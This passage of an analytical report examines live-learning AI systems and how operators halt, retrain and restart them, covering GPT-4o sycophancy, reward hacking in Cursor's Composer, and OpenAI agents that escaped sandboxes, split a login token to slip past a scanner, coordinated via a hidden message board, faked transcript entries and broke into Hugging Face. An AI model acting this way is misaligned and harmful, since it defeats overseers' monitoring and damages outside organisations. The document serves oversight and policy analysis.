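- The expert testers had no instruction to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone.
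- The trial with a small group of users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model that trains on their ratings becomes more flattering, and a trial that counts ratings records this as an improvement. The trial can't detect the fault because it relies on the same kind of ratings as the training. This is a general weakness of learning from users. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A flattering answer may please someone when they rate it but lead to a bad decision a month later.

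OpenAI rolled the model back before it had a permanent fix. Training another version straight away would have relied on the same evaluations that had just failed. Even the rollback took about a day, because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

The company then added tests for flattery to its release evaluations and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase. The programmer Simon Willison had found the company's first explanation thin, but in his post *2nd May 2025* he compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Neither explanation includes figures for how often the updated model flattered users or how much the rollback reduced it, so outsiders can't measure how large the failure was or how well the response worked.

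### Cursor's code tools

Cursor, a code editor from Anysphere, has come closer to continuous learning. Its Tab tool predicts a programmer's next edit and may suggest it. The tool learns from whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. The performance figures below come from Anysphere, and no independent group has confirmed them.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

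0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent below that threshold. GitHub apparently trained a second model for Copilot to predict acceptance and hide weak suggestions. Cursor could have done the same, but it wanted to change the weights that produced those suggestions.

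For each suggestion, training changes the weights in proportion to

reward × slope of ln(probability of that suggestion)

Training makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The training calculation is correct only for suggestions from the current model, so each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new version and collect new data. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. This method gives an operator a reason to speed up adaptation, whereas control engineers often slow it down so that a monitor has time to detect problems.

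The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. For example, if programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept 38.4% of those, or about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. If the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, the model therefore showed programmers many fewer unwanted suggestions but almost no additional useful ones.

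Composer, Cursor's second tool, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if there is no significant regression. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves each release.

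Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a trial with users. Edits that stayed in the programmer's code increased by 2.28%, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error for these small differences.

Cursor disclosed two cases of reward hacking. In the first, it had been discarding training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the chance of success is 20%. An honest attempt then has an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid request effectively has a reward of 0 because the example never reaches training. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted episodes could cause a similar bias.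 Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid requests in the data and penalising them.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not limit them, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. In both cases, Cursor corrected the training signal and continued training, and it reported no halt or rollback.

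Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, and in Tab's case Cursor counted the fall in suggestions as an improvement. No one could tell from the number of outputs alone whether a model had become more selective or had started avoiding difficult work, and people had to decide which behaviour they wanted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in live training than in simulated training, because real users complain if their work doesn't get done, while a simulated test gives a cheating model a higher score. Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking in simulated tasks for Composer 2.5, so avoiding live data would not have solved the problem. But the argument about user complaints holds only for failures that users notice, and many users of GPT‑4o approved of the behaviour that OpenAI later had to remove.

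### Missing comparisons and unnoticed failures

None of the four cases had a control group that could isolate the effect of learning from live use. Nobody could fly the same X-15 mission again with fixed gains, and Microsoft did not run a second Tay that didn't learn from its users. OpenAI and Cursor compared new versions with old ones, but such a trial shows only whether the new version did better on the chosen measures, not whether ordinary retraining on the same amount of other data would have worked as well. When a new version may arrive every five hours, there is also little time to discover harm that one version does over several months.

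A programmer may keep faulty code for months before finding the fault. Suppose 5% of a model's edits contain a security flaw, and programmers catch and remove 80% of the flawed edits and keep the rest. Then 96% of all edits survive, and 1% of all edits are flawed but uncaught. After an update, 8% of the model's edits are flawed, but the flaws are subtler and programmers catch only 40% of them. Now 96.8% of all edits survive, which looks like an improvement, but the share that are flawed and uncaught has risen to 4.8%. If training rewards edits that survive, it will favour the updated model.

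Public cases are also a selected group. Tay failed in front of its users, a fatal crash required an investigation, and Cursor chose to describe two problems it had already fixed. Operators can't report failures they never notice, so these cases show ways live learning can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

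## Halts and restarts at AI laboratories in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped models, tests and whole training runs after AI agents got past limits on what they could access. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated computers that restrict which files, programs and networks an agent can use. In nearly every case, the rule was that an agent must stay inside its sandbox and keep to its assigned task. OpenAI has published enough detail to follow several cases from the violation and its detection, through the halt and the changes made, to the restart, but most of that detail is OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

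### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI was using it internally under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a sandbox's limits, but this one often kept looking for a way around them.

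In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six successive record-breaking entries to the benchmark cited it. In another task, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model, so the model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when its program ran.

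OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour, and its controls mostly judged one action at a time. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it.

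Training a model to remember its instructions addresses a possible cause, so it might prevent failures that look nothing like the GitHub post. It is less likely to help in cases like the login token incident, because the model wrote openly that it was getting around the scanner.

Before restoring access, OpenAI reran the model with the new safeguards in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. The model still misbehaved during the replay, which tested whether the safeguards would catch it. In one case the safeguards missed, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, and the command failed only because it timed out.

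OpenAI does not give the number of replays. If there were 20 replays and the safeguards caught every serious action in them, the safeguards could still miss up to about 14% of serious actions in similar situations, at 95% confidence. The replays also did not reproduce the original situations exactly, so the model sometimes had no chance to repeat its mistake.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. A few weeks without an incident are weak evidence that the fix worked. If serious incidents had averaged one every two weeks before the pause, the chance of seeing none in four weeks would be e⁻², or about 14%, even if nothing had changed. With half as much use, it would be 37%.

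### How training rewarded the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which it does not name. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

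The model had developed this behaviour during training. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible, such as one that required files from Google Drive when the agent had no internet access. Another required an agent to set a particular time for a social media post on a page that had no way to do so. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and earned a reward.

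OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this kind of probing and serious cases of agents secretly sharing data with each other both became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI learned this only afterwards, by searching the chains of thought from past training.

Training can reinforce probing even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0 for giving up on an impossible task and 1 for finding a way around the obstacle, and probing finds one time in fifty. Probing then earns 0.02 on average, more than giving up. If the grader instead gave 0.5 for reporting that the task was broken, probing would have to succeed more than half the time to earn more than reporting. OpenAI is now expanding graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

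ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

### A restart before anyone understood the cause

The agents communicated through Artifactory, a server that OpenAI provided so that they could install software. They left notes there for other agents, and the notes grew into a message board. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

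| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet | One internal team noticed, but those who led the July response did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known holes blocked |
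| 7 July | Resumed cybersecurity tests | Staff had approved the restart with the same models |
| 8 July | Reached the internet by a new route and built a new message board | Nobody intervened |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 and 20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to stop ExploitGym and connect the agents to Hugging Face |

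The advice on 27 June is hard to justify by the rule that an operator should halt when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the value lost by halting. Stopping a test would have delayed some results, but no customer depended on the test, so even a small chance of a serious breach would have justified a halt. The staff may have thought that the sandbox would contain whatever the agents did.

The server repair in early July cleared the agents' message board and blocked only the routes they had already found. It did not change the models' weights, so the models kept the habits that training had reinforced. They were on the internet again within about a day of the restart.

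### Quarantining one model and training others

On 20 July OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut off network access for its research sandboxes. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job using the research model's family and locked away the weights. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. Four days later it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. Halting a model can therefore require searching for copies, and the operator may not have a complete list.

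Locking away the weights did not remove everything the agents had produced. On 19 July a different internal model had found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. With such material, a new model could repeat part of the attack without having learned it in training.

OpenAI stopped training the research model and expanded alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, for other models. It is building training scenarios that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task when they encounter exposed passwords or persuasive fellow agents. It is also adding reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour, although experiments show that penalising misbehaviour can hide its signs instead of preventing it. The company plans to set thresholds for deciding whether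 to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the training run or wait until the next run.

After the attack, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the model ran with the system prompt and supporting software that customers use, with no change to its weights. But the attack happened in a research setting without those protections, and a model that depends on them remains dangerous wherever somebody leaves them out.

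OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests either. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is plausible because the agents often discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI made the estimate after studying this attack in detail, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar failure.

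### What outside investigators checked

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside check on OpenAI's account. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

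OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but METR, which investigated it, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored ExploitGym worked. Most of the agents could already work out the flag, but they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' motive for the attack.

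The two accounts also seem to conflict over the agents' attempts to falsify their own records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, for example by making it look as though they had run a different command. All the faking was on a small scale, but the difference matters to an operator who plans to retrain a model on transcripts of its failures, because some of those transcripts may be wrong.

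METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report mentions every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation covered the attack but not the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned fixes, so METR could not confirm that training rewarded the probing or that the new alignment training works.

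### The August training pause

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected jobs individually to decide which could safely resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

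OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. Smaller runs cost less to stop, but they may not reveal a failure that appears only after long training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI used the pause to extend its monitoring to all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal signals for every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough programs. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves.

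OpenAI also introduced a time limit for the most serious alerts. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the run had continued after staff investigated an alert and saw no need to stop it.

### The automatic stop that failed

On 20 September a model in a training run reached the internet again. It got through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic system that should have ended the run failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours, until people stopped it. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents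 escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security improvements after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

Detection took only 15 minutes, far less than in July, when the agents had internet access for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The main weakness was the response, since about 90% of the time between the breach and the stop came after the alert. If the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, the staff took five times as long as the rule allowed.

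An automatic stop needs a backup that also works quickly. If the automatic stop fails one time in ten and people then take two and a half hours to end the run, the average delay after an alert is only 15 minutes, but one run in ten continues for the full two and a half hours. If people can end the run within 30 minutes, the average falls to three minutes or less. An operator can measure both the failure rate and the delay by stopping harmless runs as a drill.

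OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time and used the pause to work on containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing, and teams of AI agents that tried to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. They escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate.

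One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version.

OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit, or routes that the monitors would detect but the shutdown system might not close in time.

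Attacks by capable agents test a sandbox harder than the same number of ordinary runs, because the attackers look for its weakest point. But applying the 3/n formula to failed attacks does not give a violation rate for normal use. The September fixes also changed the model's surroundings more than its weights. A secure sandbox stops a model from reaching the internet but does not make it less likely to try.

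On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published further findings from a trial review earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for released products, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, presents sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring as layers that protect a model throughout its development and use.

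### Stopping a release or a training environment

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

A base model is a network that has finished its first and largest stage of training but not the later stages, which shape much of its behaviour. Rolling back to it discards the later training but keeps the first stage, which is the most expensive. This makes sense if the problem arose in the later stages, as the rise in probing did in the research model. As with the GPT‑4o rollback, repeating the same training could bring the behaviour back.

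At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks, tools and rewards in which a model practises.

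Pausing particular environments disrupts training less than pausing a whole run, because the rest of the training can continue. It can also prevent a faulty task from rewarding the same violation thousands more times. However, the operator has to know which environments are risky. In the Hugging Face case, impossible tasks about spreadsheets and social media posts had encouraged the probing, and an operator looking for dangerous cybersecurity tasks might have left them running.

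### Separating the effects of a fix

The failure in September shows that a training run can continue for hours after a correct alert. The events of early July show that a repaired server can fail again if the model using it has not changed. The pauses also show that a leading AI company can stop its most advanced training for one or two weeks and then restart it, although OpenAI reported great cost and delays.

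The cases provide much less evidence about whether retraining corrected the models. OpenAI changed both the long-running model's weights and its safeguards before restoring access, so any improvement could have come from either. OpenAI could separate the two effects by replaying the same situations with every combination of old and new weights and safeguards. If the model attempted fewer violations with the new weights, even under the old safeguards, that improvement would be due to the training. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack has no retrained version to compare, because the alignment training was applied to other models.

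OpenAI reports that improving a model's results on tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Like any withheld examples, however, these tests lose their value as evidence once developers use them to choose training methods. Keeping some incidents secret from the training team would preserve a few independent tests.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log every incident systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would ask what motivated the behaviour and how training produced it, and independent researchers would ideally do the work or at least review it. In the Hugging Face case, this would extend the outside check to the training runs and the repairs. There are probably enough incidents to investigate, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations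 about unauthorised activity by its agents and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

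## Rules and response plans for stopping or changing a deployed system

In 2026 OpenAI decided for itself when to pause training and when to restart it. Few laws take that decision away from operators, and the main duties on the subject in the most detailed one, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), do not yet apply. The United States has a working procedure for approving updates to medical devices in advance. For the largest AI models, there are only companies' own policies, voluntary federal advice and a bill in Congress.

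### Stopping and correcting a system under the EU AI Act

These duties cover *high-risk* systems, such as a bank's model for judging whether people can repay a loan. The Act assigns some to the *provider*, which develops a system and supplies it or uses it under its own name, and others to the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse an output, and can interrupt the system with a stop button, or something similar, that leaves it in a safe state. For the bank, a safe state might be a queue of applications for loan officers to read. Article 14 requires only the ability to stop the system, but under Article 26 a deployer must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system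 endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, whichever is appropriate. The article does not rank halting above retraining. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have. One wrong output does not necessarily trigger this duty, because a system can make mistakes and still comply.

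Retraining too early can destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A provider that plans to retrain should therefore save the failed system's weights first.

For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 requires providers to eliminate feedback loops in which biased outputs could influence later inputs, or to reduce them as far as possible. The bank's model has such a loop if its interest rates help cause the defaults it later trains on. The Act sets no numerical limit on these loops.

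Article 43 requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the bank described monthly retraining and its limits in the original documents, those updates need no new assessment. An emergency retrain that changes how the model treats a group of applicants might need one. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so repeating it adds work but does not require outside approval. The requirement still gives an operator a reason to halt the model first, because halting it does not trigger a new assessment.

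These duties were about to take effect when the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
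| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

So there is no record yet of whether the duties prevent repeated failures. The EU's powers over developers of general-purpose models were not postponed in the same way. In August 2026, the EU gained powers to inspect these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

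### Approving a medical device's updates in advance

A manufacturer that changes a medical device in the United States may have to submit the new version to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

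- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change.
- The *modification protocol* sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing an update.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the tests control the risks.

Suppose a hospital monitor warns nurses when an adult in intensive care is becoming unstable, and it catches 90% of such episodes. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining on new records from the same type of ward to reduce false alarms. An update passes if it causes fewer false alarms and still catches at least 90% of episodes in a test set that the training program never sees. The plan would treat four possible updates differently:

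| Update | What the manufacturer may do |
|---|---|
| A quarter fewer false alarms; catches 91% of episodes | Release it without a new submission |
| Half as many false alarms; catches 87% | Not release it, because it failed the protocol |
| Predicts instability 15 minutes ahead | Make a new submission, because the plan does not include this change |
| Works for children as well | Make a new submission, for the same reason |

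The second update might be the better product because nurses ignore alarms that are usually false, but the manufacturer cannot change the pass mark after seeing the result.

The FDA does not rule out automatic updates. The plan has to specify whether software or a person will implement each change, and whether all devices will receive the same change or each hospital's device will adapt to local data. An automatic update must pass the same kind of tests agreed in advance. Because software that keeps trying new versions will eventually pass by luck, the plan needs a large test set, or a fresh one for each attempt.

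This procedure favours planned retraining but isn't an emergency procedure. If a monitor fails in an unforeseen way, its manufacturer may have no approved change that fixes it. The FDA can separately order a recall if the device is likely to cause serious harm or death. The FDA's approval of a plan is evidence that its reviewers accepted the tests. Finding out whether the plans make patients safer would require comparing failures in devices that have them with failures in similar devices that don't.

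### Graded responses in *Deployment Corrections*

A response plan for unforeseen failures needs options between leaving a model on and shutting it down. *Deployment Corrections* sorts these into five classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| User restrictions | Ban an account, or serve only approved customers |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts an hour |
| Capability restrictions | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, or train it not to use a dangerous skill |
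| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes applications, or offer only versions built for narrow tasks |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve |

Retraining appears only as one of the capability restrictions. According to the paper, training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove its ability to produce them.

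The company should prepare before an incident by modelling threats, setting triggers, deciding who has authority to act and arranging fallbacks for customers. It then monitors the model, restricts it when a trigger is met, and repairs it before restoring service. The paper suggests giving the whole process to a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock.

The paper illustrates the choice with a hypothetical case. Users of a leaked model find ways past the filters on a second company's model, which begins to give out dangerous biological information. The second company considers leaving the model on for trusted customers but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it shuts off access for everyone. It then uses the leaked model to train better detection systems, tests them and restores the service without changing its own model.

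*Deployment Corrections* recommends the narrowest restriction that contains the problem, because a shutdown can break customers' products and lead those customers to switch to a competitor. The paper borrows its procedure from computer security and doesn't test it on AI incidents. The framework works only while the developer controls access to the model, because nobody can enforce most of these restrictions once the weights are public.

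### The 30-minute rule and who may stop a run

The same question of authority arises inside a laboratory before a model is released. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule for training and testing. Staff who receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out the violation within 30 minutes. The monitoring that produces these alerts is mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For the more capable Astra, it covers all use with tools.

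The rule favours halting when it is unclear whether an alert is real. A pause that wastes $50,000 of computing time but would prevent $5 million of harm from a real breach is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real.

OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern. The two periods together allow an hour before a pause, plus however long detection takes. That would have been fast enough in July, because in OpenAI's replay of the attack the new monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

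In the September escape, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The staff apparently assumed that the run didn't need to be stopped because the software hadn't stopped it. A rule that relies on both people and software should require people to act when the software does not.

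OpenAI's answer was Control Room, a central service announced in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can no longer get output from the model. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request, so an outage also halts the research. The job's program may keep running, but it can do little without the model.

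The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor gives the order to stop. The 30 minutes allowed for that decision are about 50 times as long, so stopping jobs sooner depends mostly on deciding faster. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no count of the jobs it has stopped, rightly or wrongly.

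### What an operator must know before a restart

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally, each document would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of continuing. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls the full standard an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Control Room puts part of the idea into practice, since every research job that uses a model as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case.

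The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises what the guidelines recommend:

- Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- They should keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders.
- They should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
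- Before a run, they should let earlier versions of the model attack the sandbox, after a safety analysis.
- During the run, a monitor should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

The guidelines combine halting with retraining, but they cover only reinforcement learning. After that stage, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and before it moves from internal use to the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

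For investigations, the guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can change them later. But if an agent disguises a command as it runs it, the stored transcript will contain a false entry. METR found disguised commands in some transcripts of the July attack, so investigators also need records from the servers and networks that the agent used.

A requirement to document safety is weak if nobody has defined how much safety is enough. The essay *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* reports a search for published criteria for resuming work after a halt. The search found mostly the phrase "reduced to an acceptable level", with no definition of acceptable. The main exception was a scale of security levels for protecting model weights, which does not cover model behavior. One proposal the essay cites sets a higher threshold for resuming than for stopping, as the simulated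 rover's controller did, but does not specify either threshold.

On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary advice on agents that get around their operator's controls by taking significant actions without instruction. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the ten practices include written shutdown policies, which should also apply when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Operators should keep the weights and the environment for investigators. Before restarting the agents, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should find the risk acceptable.

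Those technical checks concern containment, so a model with unchanged weights could pass all of them. An operator could then restart a model that is just as inclined to break out, as OpenAI did in July. A stronger restart rule would also require evidence from replaying the incident with the retrained model.

### The AI Kill Switch bill

Congress is considering whether to require a way to halt AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the U.S. House of Representatives lists as H.R. 9917, dated 23 July. It was still a proposal in August, when Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

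The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering such systems to others. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users and shut the model down. The sponsors' draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would also require the Homeland Security secretary to consider a graded scheme much like the one in *Deployment Corrections*, including a switch to a backup or an earlier version.

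Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary could order a company to act after a *covered incident*, such as interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. The company would have to preserve the weights and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and that the government would not have its own switch.

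The bill clearly favors halting over retraining, which it does not require. It also sets no test that a halted model must pass before it returns. The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because its definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing and the agents were taking a test, although they had left the controlled environment. Most of the activity also came from a research model that OpenAI never sold.

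The sponsors' draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed that attack, so the main provisions were already written, though critics quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) call the bill a hasty reaction to it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a more serious objection. He doubts that the government could use the law quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and he expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu replies that no current law guarantees that the largest developers can shut a model down at all.

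The events at OpenAI support a narrower version of each argument. A tested switch would have shortened the September escape, but it would have made no difference in June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue. A switch is also useless if nobody knows there is anything to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, twelve some of the time, and twenty never.
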